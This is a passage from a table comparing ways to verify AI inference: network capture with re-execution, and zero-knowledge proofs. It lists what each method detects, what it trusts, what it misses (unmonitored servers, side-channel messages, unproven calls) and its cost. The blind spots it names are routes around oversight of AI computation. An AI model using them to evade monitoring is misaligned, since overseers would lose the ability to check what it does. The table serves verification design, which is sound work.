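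| Network capture with re-execution | Unlogged calls on the monitored servers, and inputs that don't explain the output | Each side's own devices, and the guards and inspectors | Work on other servers, and small messages through side channels | A target of less than 10% of the hardware cost |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Any input except the one in the statement | The cryptography and the proof software | Calls without a proof | Roughly 70 to 95 times the GPU time of ordinary inference for each proven call |
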